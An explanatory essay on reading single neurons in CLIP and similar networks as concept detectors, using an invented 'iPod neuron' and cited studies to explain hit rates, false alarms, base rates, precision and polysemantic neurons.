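# Reading a Single Neuron as a Concept Detector in Multimodal Networks

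## What it means to call a unit "the iPod neuron"

An artificial neural network that processes images consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the numbers it receives from the previous layer. Training sets the neurons' weights without anyone deciding in advance what most of the neurons will respond to, so people try to work that out afterwards. A common method is to run a large collection of images through the network and look for what the images that activate a neuron most strongly have in common. If those images all show iPods, people call the neuron "the iPod neuron".

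Once a neuron is called "the iPod neuron", it is easy to infer that a new image shows an iPod because the neuron fires strongly on it. Few people would state this inference outright, but anyone who reads a labelled activation as an observation about the picture relies on it. Multimodal networks, of which CLIP is the standard example, learn from images and text together. The inference is especially tempting in these networks because some of their neurons respond to a thing in so many forms that a one-word name seems to fit.

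### How CLIP matches images with captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Earlier image classifiers had usually learned a fixed list of categories, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CLIP learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. To cover many subjects, the researchers searched for text containing any of 500,000 terms, a list that began with every word occurring at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. The list almost certainly included the iPod, given how famous the product was.

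CLIP has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for a caption. A final linear step brings both lists to the same length, so that one can compare them as directions in a shared space. These lists are the embeddings, and the measure of comparison is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training compares every image with every caption in a batch of 32,768 image–caption pairs. It then adjusts both encoders to make the true pairs more similar and the mismatched pairs, of which each batch has more than a billion, less similar. This procedure does not assign concepts to neurons. If a neuron comes to respond to iPods, it does so because that response helped match images with captions.

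The same comparison makes CLIP a classifier. To sort an image x into one of several categories, the user writes a caption for each, typically "A photo of a" followed by the category's name, and computes

p(k | x) = exp(s · cos(f(x), g(tₖ))) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(f(x), g(tⱼ)))

Here f(x) is the embedding of the image, g(tₖ) is the embedding of the k-th caption, and s is a scaling factor that CLIP learned in training and that Radford and colleagues capped at 100. This method is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the categories. The best CLIP model classified 76.2 percent of ImageNet images correctly this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images.

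In an invented example, s is 100 and an image has a cosine of 0.26 with the caption for "iPod", 0.24 with "remote control" and 0.20 with "apple". The formula then gives probabilities of about 88, 12 and 0.2 percent. If "iPod" is removed from the list, the probability of "remote control" rises to 98 percent for the same image. CLIP's 88 percent for "iPod" therefore measures how well that caption matches the image relative to the other captions listed, not the chance that the picture contains an iPod. The formula also has no term for any single neuron. A neuron can affect the result only through the embedding f(x), to which many other neurons also contribute.

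### What counts as a neuron

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a toy case. A neuron receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products, which gives 0.666. It then applies a non-linearity, here the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has only negative weights; its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is 0. Anyone who reports an activation has to say whether they measured it before or after the non-linearity, since the ReLU turns both strongly and slightly negative sums into 0.

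A neuron in CLIP gives more than one number per image. Radford and colleagues trained five versions of CLIP with a ResNet, a convolutional network, as the image encoder and three with a Vision Transformer. A convolutional network slides each learned filter across the image and records a value at every position, producing a map called a channel. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position on that map, but in the literature on named neurons the word mostly refers to the whole channel, as it must in "iPod neuron".

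Getting one number from a channel requires pooling its values across positions. In *CLIP enrichment circuits*, Hough, Liu and Ryan studied the RN50 version of CLIP, whose last convolutional stage ends in a ReLU layer with 2,048 channels, and averaged each channel's map. Whether a neuron "fired strongly" can depend on the pooling method. If a small iPod in the corner of a photograph produces 9.8 at one position of a 49-position map and 0 everywhere else, the maximum is 9.8 but the average is only 0.2.

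A Vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Each layer contains a small feed-forward network, and the neurons people study are usually the hidden units of that network, each with one activation per patch. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) uses "neuron" in the same sense for GPT-J, a language model that receives images through a separate encoder. In that model, unit 2019 in layer 14 responds to horses.

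Readers can thus check a claim about "the iPod neuron" only if it specifies the neuron's model, layer and number. These details matter because separately trained models do not develop the same neurons. Every CLIP model that researchers have examined for geographical neurons has one for Australia, but only some have one for the United Kingdom. OpenAI's *Microscope*, an online collection of visualisations, gives every neuron in the networks it covers its own link, partly to end confusion about which version of a model a claim concerns.

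### The Spider-Man neuron and the Halle Berry neuron

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) made named neurons in CLIP famous with *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, published the same year as CLIP. They examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, mainly RN50x4, a scaled-up ResNet with about four times the compute of RN50. They looked at the dataset images that activated each neuron most. They also used feature visualisation, which generates artificial images by adjusting the pixels to raise a neuron's activation as high as possible. Finally, they rendered English words as images and recorded which words each neuron responded to most.

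Their best-known find is neuron 244 of RN50x4, which responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of the character, and to pictures of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues contrast it with a neuron from Inception v1, an older network trained on images alone, that responds to photographs of human faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text. They call neurons like 244 multimodal. The term can mislead, because the neuron is in the image encoder and never receives a caption. It responds to writing only when the writing is part of the picture.

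The researchers found many more such neurons, for public figures, emotions, regions of the world, holidays, colours, art styles and brands. They judged 76 percent of a sample of 50 neurons from the layer to be interpretable, with a confidence interval from 64 to 88 percent. That share is high, but it rests on the judgement of people looking at the strongest stimuli. They called a neuron "interpretable" if they could make sense of its responses, which did not require testing a name for it against a large set of ordinary images.

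The comparison with the human brain caught the public's attention. In 2005 the neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and his colleagues described single neurons in patients who had electrodes implanted in the brain. One neuron, in the hippocampus, fired for the actress Halle Berry. According to *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022), it responded to different photographs of her, including some of her disguised as Catwoman. When OpenAI announced the CLIP results, it added that the neuron responded to sketches of her and to her written name, but not to other names. It also said that the Spider-Man neuron bore "a remarkable resemblance" to the Halle Berry neuron.

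We can conclude less from the resemblance between CLIP neurons and biological neurons than the publicity suggested. Feucht finds the analogy a little odd, since CLIP's training objective pushes the image encoder towards the kind of high-level meaning that captions express. She adds that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, has since come to doubt that line of work. The 2022 hippocampus study compares CLIP with the brain, but it uses fMRI, which measures blood flow in small volumes of tissue that each hold a vast number of cells. A good match there would be evidence about patterns across the whole region, but very little evidence about whether one artificial neuron resembles one biological neuron. Even a perfect analogy would not settle what a CLIP neuron's activation shows about a photograph, because that depends on how the CLIP neuron behaves.

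Goh and colleagues warn that calling these units "concept neurons", a term neuroscientists have used for the biological cases, "might encourage people to overinterpret these artificial neurons". They prefer to think of them as a visual version of a topic feature. The comparison comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. A topic feature has a high value for a whole group of related words. CLIP's neurons also respond to groups of related things. One for Barack Obama fires, more weakly, for Michelle Obama, one for the morning fires for pictures of breakfast, and one for yellow fires for the written words "banana" and "lemon".

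A concept neuron for the iPod would respond to a particular kind of device, whereas a topic neuron might also respond, less strongly, to white earphones, other music players, Apple's logo, or advertisements from the years when iPods sold well. A topic can also include less obvious associations. In an older word embedding that Goh and colleagues reproduce for comparison, "iPod" is among the nearest neighbours of "Xbox". Both kinds of neuron could have the same top images and so get the same label.

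### What is on record about iPods

The iPod appears in the CLIP literature as part of a typographic attack, not as the name of a neuron. Goh and colleagues also studied these attacks, in which someone changes a model's classification of an image by placing a misleading word in it. In the most familiar example, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* brought this example to a wider audience.

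The researchers found the "iPod" attack through a brute-force search of ImageNet class names, looking for short ones that worked as attacks by themselves. The search also returned "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "shark" and "library". It showed that the word "iPod" changes CLIP's output, but it did not identify a neuron that responds to the word. The researchers found some other attacks by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. Those attacks make CLIP classify images as piggy banks, waste containers and Siamese cats.

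Nobody appears to have reported a neuron in CLIP that responds specifically to iPods, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. The layer that Goh and colleagues studied has thousands of neurons, and several of those they display respond to brands. An iPod neuron may therefore be among the visualisations that OpenAI has released for every neuron in RN50x4.

It would be too easy to find a candidate for the iPod neuron. Hough, Liu and Ryan built a tool that draws a word as a picture, records the average activation of every channel, and returns the channel with the highest value. At first it kept returning a channel that responded to any text, so they subtracted the activations for the meaningless string "eeeeee", which made the results more specific. They then ran the 10,000 most common English words through the network to build a lookup from words to neurons. They describe neurons for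 "Trump", "Buddha" and "hat", but none for "iPod". The tool would still return one of the 2,048 channels for "iPod", because it always picks the most active channel, even if that channel has little to do with music players.

The closest documented equivalent of an iPod neuron is in GPT-2 Small, a language model that processes only text. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of the internal features of language models, lists a GPT-2 Small feature that another language model labelled "references to Apple iPod products". The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder rather than a single neuron. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a few active features out of a learned set of 24,576. The iPod feature is active on 0.015 percent of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it raises the model's scores for "iPod", "Nano", "Touch" and "shuffle", but also for "Genie".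 The entry makes it plausible that networks can form something specific to iPods, but it doesn't show how a neuron in CLIP would respond to a photograph.

The iPod neuron is an imagined channel in the last convolutional layer of a CLIP ResNet, and the images that activate it most strongly all show iPods. Any activation value given for it is invented. The classifications of images bearing the word "iPod" are real results, but they describe CLIP's overall output rather than the activation of a single neuron.

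### Five claims in one name

Someone who calls this channel "the iPod neuron" and relies on the name may be asserting as many as five things:

1. Detection: when the activation is high, that is enough to conclude that the image shows an iPod.
2. Exclusivity: nothing unrelated to iPods excites the neuron.
3. Object: the neuron signals the device itself and not its written name.
4. Use: the network relies on this neuron when it classifies an image as an iPod.
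5. Completeness: when the neuron is silent, the network has not registered an iPod.

The top images support the first claim only for activations as high as those they produce, and they mostly don't settle the other four. It is useful to distinguish the five claims because a neuron can satisfy one but not the next.

A neuron can be a good iPod detector without being exclusive to iPods. Exclusivity would follow from detection if a high activation guaranteed an iPod in every possible image, but in practice people judge detection on a particular set of images. Suppose the neuron also fires for parking meters. It might still be an excellent detector on photographs from an electronics shop, where parking meters never appear, but it would be a poor one on street scenes. Such a case is plausible, since *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) reports that single neurons in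 CLIP have large effects on images of several different concepts.

A neuron can appear to detect iPods when it responds only to the word "iPod". This can happen if every test image containing the word shows the device beside its packaging. A picture of an apple with a note reading "iPod" would reveal the difference, because the neuron would respond even though no device is present.

Saying that CLIP uses the neuron is different from saying that the neuron detects iPods, because use depends on what happens after the neuron fires. A neuron could track the presence of iPods perfectly while later layers gave its activation almost no weight in the embedding. A researcher could then use it to detect iPods, but it would explain almost nothing about why CLIP answers "iPod".

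Completeness means that the neuron seldom misses an iPod and also that the network doesn't recognise iPods without it. If the neuron doesn't fire for half of all iPods, it has a poor hit rate, but the network may still recognise those iPods because other neurons may together carry the information. OpenAI gives the example of San Francisco. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken there, but the researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and didn't find one.

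## What a high activation says about the image: thresholds, precision and base rates

The detection claim is that a high activation is enough to conclude that the image shows an iPod. To test it, we pick a threshold θ and use the neuron as a simple classifier. We label an image x "iPod" if its activation a(x) exceeds θ, and "no iPod" otherwise. We can then count the false positives and false negatives.

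### From a threshold to a probability

Four quantities describe such a classifier:

- The hit rate, or recall, H = P(a > θ | iPod), is the share of iPod images that exceed the threshold.
- The false alarm rate, F = P(a > θ | no iPod), is the share of images without an iPod that exceed it.
- The base rate, π = P(iPod), is the share of all images in the collection that show an iPod.
- The precision, P(iPod | a > θ), is the share of images above the threshold that show an iPod.

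The detection claim is about precision. The hit rate and the false alarm rate start from what the image shows and give the chance of a high activation, whereas somebody who relies on the neuron's name reasons in the other direction, from the activation to the image. Bayes' rule connects the two directions, and counting images is enough to derive it. In a collection of N images, πN show an iPod, and HπN of those exceed the threshold. The remaining (1 − π)N images add F(1 − π)N false alarms. Dividing the hits by everything above the threshold cancels N and leaves

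precision = Hπ / (Hπ + F(1 − π))

Suppose that the iPod neuron has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Both figures are invented and generous. On a test set in which half the images show iPods, the precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.0005), or 99.9 percent. With the same threshold, the precision is much lower on a collection in which one image in 10,000 shows an iPod. A million such images include 100 that show an iPod, and 90 of these exceed the threshold. About 1,000 of the 999,900 images without an iPod also exceed it. Only 90 of the 1,090 images above the threshold show an iPod, so the precision is 8.3 percent.

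Written as odds, the same rule separates what the neuron contributes from what the collection contributes:

P(iPod | a > θ) / P(no iPod | a > θ) = (H / F) × π / (1 − π)

The ratio H / F is 900 here, so a high activation multiplies the odds that the image shows an iPod by 900. But the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so they are still about 11 to 1 against. With these error rates, at least one image in about 900 must show an iPod before a high activation makes one more likely than not. Reaching 90 percent precision when one image in 10,000 shows an iPod would require a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 with the same hit rate.

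The neuron's activation can therefore be excellent evidence for an iPod without being enough to conclude that there is one. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Using the neuron to detect iPods gives the right answer for 99.90 percent of the million images above, but always answering "no iPod" would be right for 99.99 percent.

### What the strongest images leave out

The top images reveal only part of a neuron's behaviour. Suppose that the threshold in the example was an activation of 5, and that the 1,090 images above it break down as follows (these figures are invented as well):

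| Activation | Images | Images showing an iPod | Share showing an iPod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 12 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 8 to 12 | 70 | 36 | 51% |
| 5 to 8 | 1,000 | 34 | 3.4% |

The 20 images that activate the neuron most strongly all show iPods, and the name "iPod neuron" is safe for activations above 12. But only 20 of the 100 iPods in the collection activate it that strongly. Lowering the threshold from 12 to 8 raises the hit rate to 56 percent but reduces precision to 62 percent. Lowering it to 5 gives the earlier figures of a 90 percent hit rate and 8.3 percent precision. A researcher who looks only at the top 20 images can't see this decline in precision, because every false alarm has a lower activation. Some false alarms might come from concepts unrelated to iPods, and others from the written word "iPod".

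The distribution of real activations makes this sort of surprise likely. Goh and colleagues report that the activations of CLIP's neurons cluster around zero and become roughly exponentially rarer towards the extremes. If the activations for a million images followed an exponential distribution exactly, about 4,500 images would reach at least half the activation of the twentieth-strongest image. The top 20 would make up less than half a percent of those. On ordinary pictures, the neuron's activations will mostly be of a size that the top images don't represent.

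### Sampling every level of activation

Goh and colleagues argue that understanding a neuron requires looking at its full range of activations, including weak and negative ones. For several neurons, they divided the range between the most negative and the most positive activation into bands of equal width and drew a fixed number of images for each band. The images came from a validation set with the same distribution as CLIP's training data, and they had to run the neuron on millions of them to fill the outermost bands. A person then sorted the sampled images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The share of each category in a band estimates P(category | activation), which is the neuron's precision for that category at that level of activation.

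The researchers measured activations before the ReLU to preserve negative values. They expressed each activation in standard deviations from zero because a neuron's raw scale is arbitrary. The distribution of activations has much thicker tails than a bell curve, which is why values of 30 standard deviations occur.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" describes a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model. They labelled about 650 images for it, and more than 90 percent of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. This is good support for a claim that the neuron detects Trump-related images, but not that it detects only pictures of him, since it also responds to effigies, caricatures and "Make America Great Again" hats.

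Goh and colleagues collected photographs of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone and compared the neuron's median activation for each person. Trump's was the highest, but people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, also activated the neuron, more weakly. The researchers describe the neuron as a landscape of associations in which Trump is the tallest peak. An activation far above this neuron's average may therefore come from a photograph of Pence.

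The images in each band occur at their natural frequency, so the plot already reflects the base rate and readers don't need to apply Bayes' rule separately. But that base rate comes from CLIP's own data, which OpenAI collected in 2019, when Trump was president. If pictures related to him were a tenth as common in another collection, and the neuron's error rates stayed the same, odds of 9 to 1 (90 percent precision) would fall to 0.9 to 1 (47 percent).

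To estimate the precision above a threshold from several bands, one has to weight each band by the number of images that fall in it. In the iPod table, only 8.3 percent of the images above the threshold show an iPod, but in a sample with equally many images from each of the three bands, about 52 percent would. Equal sampling gives this higher figure because the weakest band holds most of the images but gets only a third of the weight.

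A neuron's name can stop fitting at lower activations. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for what they call the East Africa neuron, although they report that it responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and Ghana is in West Africa. At the strongest activations they found flags, country names, maps, and the logos of television networks and mobile phone companies. At medium activations, which are far more common, the images seemed to be mostly about ethnicity, and people of African descent predominated. The researchers suggest that any picture of a person gives weak evidence about region through ethnicity, while flags are rare but give strong evidence. They had not seen such a distinct change between medium and strong activations in any other neuron they had studied closely.

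Someone who named this neuron after its top images and then read a medium activation as "this picture is from Africa" would in effect be inferring a place from a person's appearance. They couldn't detect the mistake by looking at the top images, and adjusting the threshold within the medium range wouldn't remove it. For a neuron associated with mental illness, the content changes more gradually with activation strength. Its strongest activations come from content about mental illness, such as the words "depression" and "psychology", while its low to middle range covers common negative emotions such as sadness.

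### Why these plots do not show missed iPods

Plots of this kind estimate precision but show very little about recall. In the example's million images, the neuron misses ten iPods, which lie below the threshold among almost 999,000 other images, or about one in 100,000. If another neuron missed half of all iPods, the share would still be only one in 20,000. In either case, a sample of 50 images from the bands near zero would almost certainly contain no iPod, so the two neurons would look identical at that end of the plot. Goh and colleagues also note that misses for a rare category are hard to see among the many other images near zero.

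Measuring recall requires starting with pictures from the category, here iPods, and checking how the neuron responds to them. The comparison of public figures at microphones follows this approach. Representative pictures are hard to find, though. Goh and colleagues used an image search and removed photographs that did not show the person's face clearly. This is reasonable for comparing people, but it gives little information about recall on photographs taken from behind or in a crowd. A search for "iPod" would probably favour product shots in the same way, and a neuron could respond to nearly all of those but miss an iPod half hidden in someone's hand.

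### False alarms in a scene classifier

Two studies from 2024 measured hits and false alarms for a whole layer of labeled neurons in a ResNet50V2 that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, including bathrooms, streets and skyscrapers. This network is not multimodal, so the error rates don't transfer to CLIP. But the studies show what can happen when researchers test neuron labels on images that the labels do not cover.

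In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) labelled the 64 neurons of the network's dense layer, just before its output. They used three methods: applying formal logic to a hierarchy of about two million concepts drawn from Wikipedia, matching neurons with common English words using CLIP (CLIP-Dissect), and asking GPT-4. To test each label, they searched Google Images for it and compared the neuron's response to those pictures with its response to the pictures for all other labels.

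Neuron 7, which CLIP-Dissect had labelled "bathroom", was active on 93.3 percent of the bathroom images and 44.1 percent of the others. According to the paper's captions, these are the shares of images on which the neuron exceeded 80 percent of its maximum activation. That is almost certainly a mistake, because a follow-up by the same group gives identical figures for other neurons under the heading of any activation above zero. The difference matters because a neuron that comes close to its maximum on 44 percent of unrelated images would be far less useful than one that is merely active on them.

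Even on the more favorable reading, the neuron's activity is weak evidence that an image shows a bathroom. The neuron is about 2.1 times as likely to activate for a bathroom image as for another image. If half of the images show bathrooms, 68 percent of those that activate the neuron are bathroom images. If one in ten does, the figure is 19 percent. Dalal and colleagues nevertheless count the label as confirmed, because their criterion tests only recall. It requires at least 80 percent of the target images to activate the neuron, however often other images do. The other two methods labeled the same neuron "toothbrush, pipage" and "Indoor Home Decor", and both labels failed the test.

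The researchers also tested whether confirmed neurons respond more strongly to their target images than to others, and for most labels the difference was statistically significant. This means that the two sets of activations probably differ, but they may still overlap too much for anyone to tell from one activation which set an image belongs to. In the images held back for this test, for example, a neuron labelled "slope" was active on 91 percent of the target images and 69 percent of the rest, a significant difference (p = 0.02).

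One of the better results came from a neuron labelled "cross walk", which was active on 89 percent of the pictures of crosswalks and 29 percent of the others. Most of the crosswalk pictures that did not activate it were computer-generated, whereas the network had learned from photographs. Many of the false alarms showed other parts of roads, so the neuron may respond to street scenes more generally.

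The low threshold accounts for a large part of the false alarms, as Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) found in the follow-up, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*. They raised the threshold in steps and measured the false alarm rate on the Google pictures and again on photographs from ADE20K, the collection on which the network had been trained. For 1,050 of the ADE20K photographs, crowd workers had filled in missing object labels. The results for two of the neurons, as percentages of images without the named object, were:

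| Label and source of images | Above 0 | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation, Google | 85.0 | 58.0 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
| Central reservation, ADE20K | 44.9 | 34.3 | 14.9 | 3.8 |
| Buffet, Google | 32.7 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Buffet, ADE20K | 40.1 | 25.8 | 9.5 | 1.8 |

A high threshold removes most false positives. The "central reservation" neuron, named after the strip that divides a road, activates above zero on most unrelated pictures but exceeds 60 percent of its maximum on only about 3 percent of them. Raising the threshold also loses hits, and the neuron's hit rate of 95.5 percent counts any activation above zero. Even if the hit rate stayed that high at the 60 percent threshold, which is unlikely, precision would be only about 25 percent on a collection of Google pictures in which one in 100 shows a central reservation.

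The table also shows that a neuron's false alarm rate depends on which other images are in the collection. In the follow-up, there were generally fewer false alarms on ADE20K, but the "buffet" neuron had more at every threshold, perhaps because ADE20K includes many dining rooms and kitchens.

The follow-up then confuses false alarm rate with precision. The "buffet" neuron has a false alarm rate of 12.4 percent at the 20 percent threshold, and the paper concludes that when the neuron exceeds this threshold, it has detected a buffet and is wrong in at most about 12.4 percent of cases. But 12.4 percent is the share of images without a buffet on which the neuron exceeds the threshold. The share of detections that are wrong also depends on how common buffets are. The neuron was active at all on 83.6 percent of buffet pictures, so its hit rate at the higher threshold can't exceed that. Even with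 a hit rate of 83.6 percent, about 13 percent of detections are wrong if half of the images show buffets, which is close to the paper's figure. If one image in 100 shows a buffet, about 94 percent are wrong.

### Scores that need no threshold

Since every threshold gives a different pair of hit rate and precision, researchers often prefer a score that covers all thresholds at once. A common one is average precision. One lowers the threshold step by step, notes the recall Rₖ and the precision Pₖ at each step, and computes

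AP = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ

which approximates the area under the curve of precision against recall. A perfect ranking, with every iPod above every other image, scores 1. A random ranking scores about as much as the base rate. Average precision therefore removes the choice of threshold but keeps the dependence on the base rate. For the invented iPod neuron, using the thresholds 12, 8 and 5, it comes to about 0.45 on the million images. On a test set that is half iPods it would be about 0.95 or higher.

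In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, a study of language models, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) treat each neuron as a separate classifier for a concept such as "cat". They call it an expert neuron for that concept if its average precision passes a cut-off, which they vary between 0.5 and 0.9. The test set for each concept has 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other things, so the base rate is about 29 percent, far higher than the share of sentences about cats in ordinary text.

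Suppose that, at some threshold, one of these "expert" neurons has 90 percent recall and 90 percent precision on a test set of 400 sentences about cats and 1,000 about other things. It then has 360 hits and 40 false alarms, a false alarm rate of 4 percent. With the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision would be about 2 percent in a body of text where one sentence in 1,000 is about cats.

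In a pilot study, Fedzechkina and colleagues doubled the number of sentences without the concept to 2,000 and found that, at high cut-offs, the set of expert neurons varied more from one random sample to the next. They suggest that the larger set was more likely to include sentences related to the concept, or that it activated more neurons with several meanings. Base rates may also contribute. The neuron just described would have 80 false alarms, and its precision would fall from 90 percent to 82, so it could drop below a strict cut-off without having changed. This doesn't undermine their main result, because that result doesn't depend on any single neuron being a good detector. They measured how many expert neurons each pair of concepts shared and compared this with human judgements of how similar the concepts are. In the largest model the correlation reached 0.79, and it was highest at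 the loosest cut-off.

Another family of scores describes how specialised a neuron is. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, define the saliency of a neuron for a concept as the normalised mutual information between the two, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They define the selectivity of neuron i for concept j as that concept's share of the neuron's total saliency:

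selectivity(i, j) = saliency(i, j) / Σ꜀ saliency(i, c)

As they acknowledge, the result depends on how many concepts are in the sum. Suppose that the iPod neuron has a saliency of 0.10 for iPods and 0.01 for every other concept. Its selectivity for iPods is 0.53 if the sum includes nine other concepts, but 0.09 if it includes 99. A low score can therefore result from a long list of concepts, and a high score can result from a list that omits the concepts that would have caused false alarms. Mutual information also ignores direction, so a neuron whose activation reliably falls for iPods would score as well as one whose activation rises.

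Knauer and colleagues applied these measures to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using hospital emergency records and treating diagnostic codes as the concepts. Fewer than 1 percent of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for a particular diagnosis. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) had used a related pair of measures on an earlier version of the network. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had not found a grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one concept. These results show that a neuron can pass a significance test for a concept and still be far from exclusive to it. They don't estimate how many selective neurons CLIP contains, because CLIP is a very different network from one applied to medical tables.

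These scores can differ for the same neuron and all be correct. On the million images in the example, the iPod neuron has an average precision of about 0.45, although the mean of its hit rate and its rate of correct rejections is 95 percent. The second figure is strong evidence that the neuron separates iPods from other images. Someone who wants to act on a high activation in that collection needs the precision at the chosen threshold.

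### Choosing the strongest of several images

Single neurons do very well at one task that involves no threshold. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*. Their method, NeuronClassifier, first labels all of a network's neurons with CLIP-Dissect, using a list of 30,427 words. For a target such as "rug", it takes the neuron whose activations best match that label. It then runs several images, only one of which shows a rug, through the network and selects the image that activates the neuron most.

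In the main experiment each trial had four images, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Single neurons from the ResNet-50 version of CLIP were right 89.8 percent of the time. Matching the images with the written name of the object, as CLIP normally does, was right 97.4 percent of the time. An accuracy of 89.8 percent is impressive for a single neuron, though it means about four times as many errors as matching by name.

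Single neurons had an even larger advantage over matching images with words in CVCL, a much smaller model trained on video from a camera on one child's head and on what the parents said. For objects named in that speech, accuracy was 36.2 percent with image-word matching and 79.5 percent with single neurons. Single neurons also reached 76.8 percent for objects never named in it. A labelled neuron can therefore carry information about an object that the model's own text matching does not use.

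The conditions were favourable, since each picture showed a single object on a white background and Ke and colleagues had also used these pictures, among other material, to label the neurons. They could test only the objects that had been matched to a neuron, which for CLIP was somewhat more than half of the 200 kinds. As a control, they labelled a version of CVCL with random weights in its image encoder, and CLIP-Dissect still assigned neurons to about 28 percent of the objects. A neuron can evidently be given an object's name in a network that has learned nothing about objects, which is a good reason to test the name afterwards.

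The main difference from detection is that the right answer is always among the images. A neuron can succeed by responding only slightly more to the rug than to the other three pictures, even if it responds strongly to all four. With the error rates assumed earlier, the iPod neuron would respond most to the iPod in at least 89.7 percent of four-image trials, because that is how often the iPod exceeds the threshold while the other three pictures stay below it. This figure doesn't depend on how common iPods are, so it is the same for the collection where the neuron's precision is 99.9 percent and the one where it is 8.3 percent.

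The CLIP result still allows a rough estimate of how well the neurons would work as detectors. They failed in 10.2 percent of the trials, and each failure requires at least one of three wrong pictures to activate the neuron more strongly than the right one. A randomly chosen wrong picture must therefore do so at least 3.4 percent of the time, averaged over the objects tested. In a collection of 10,000 such pictures with one target, about 340 or more would on average activate the neuron more strongly than the target. Any threshold low enough to detect the target would also accept all of those pictures.

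## Several concepts in one neuron

Some of the roughly 1,000 false alarms in the invented collection might show headphones, and others parking meters. Both kinds lower the neuron's precision, but only the parking meters count against the exclusivity claim, which is that nothing unrelated to iPods excites the neuron. To test that claim, we have to find out what else excites the neuron and whether those things are related to iPods.

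### Facets, associations and unrelated concepts

A neuron can respond to very different images of one concept. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune studied the "grocery store" neuron in an image classifier, which responds to rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the parking lot. These kinds of image are the neuron's facets. An iPod neuron could have facets too, since an iPod Classic has a wheel, an early Shuffle has no screen, and an iPod Touch looks like a phone. Someone who knew only the Classic might think the neuron responded to unrelated gadgets, even though "iPod" would be the correct name for it.

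A neuron's name can be correct and still mislead. When Nguyen and colleagues generated images to excite the grocery store neuron, the network's top label for some of them was "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" second. This happened because many of the training photographs labelled "grocery store" show little except rows of apples or artichokes. A close-up of fruit may therefore excite the neuron strongly even when no shop is visible.

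A neuron can also respond to things that people associate with its main concept, as CLIP's Barack Obama neuron does to Michelle Obama. Goh and colleagues also found an entrepreneurship neuron that fires for California on a map and a cold neuron that fires for the Arctic. Similarly, an iPod neuron might fire for headphones. This would be consistent with the exclusivity claim, since headphones are related to iPods, but a picture of headphones would still be a false positive. A higher threshold should remove many of these false positives because associated things usually activate a neuron less than its main concept.

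Sometimes the concepts are unrelated. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example, unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The paper calls such neurons polysemantic. An iPod neuron that also fired for parking meters would be polysemantic, and raising the threshold would not necessarily exclude parking meters, because they might excite it as much as iPods do. CLIP also has polysemantic neurons. One responds to both waste containers and necklaces, and another affects CLIP's output for both ships and cars.

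Goh and colleagues noticed that the concepts in CLIP's polysemantic neurons often seem linked. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to actors and velociraptors. They call such concepts "conjoined", meaning that the concepts overlap superficially in one facet, here the spelling, and the neuron's response then generalizes from that overlap in several directions. An iPod neuron, for example, might respond to the written word "tripod" because it contains "pod", and then to photographs of tripods. Goh and colleagues suggest that conjoined concepts may be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the two apart, or that they make it easier to pack many concepts into a layer. They have not ruled out coincidence, because each concept has so many facets that some will overlap by chance.

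| Relation between the concepts | Documented example | Invented iPod example | Does exclusivity hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facets of one concept | Inside and outside of a grocery store | Classic, Shuffle and Touch | Yes |
| Association | Barack and Michelle Obama | iPods and headphones | Yes, but with false alarms |
| None | Cats and cars | iPods and parking meters | No |
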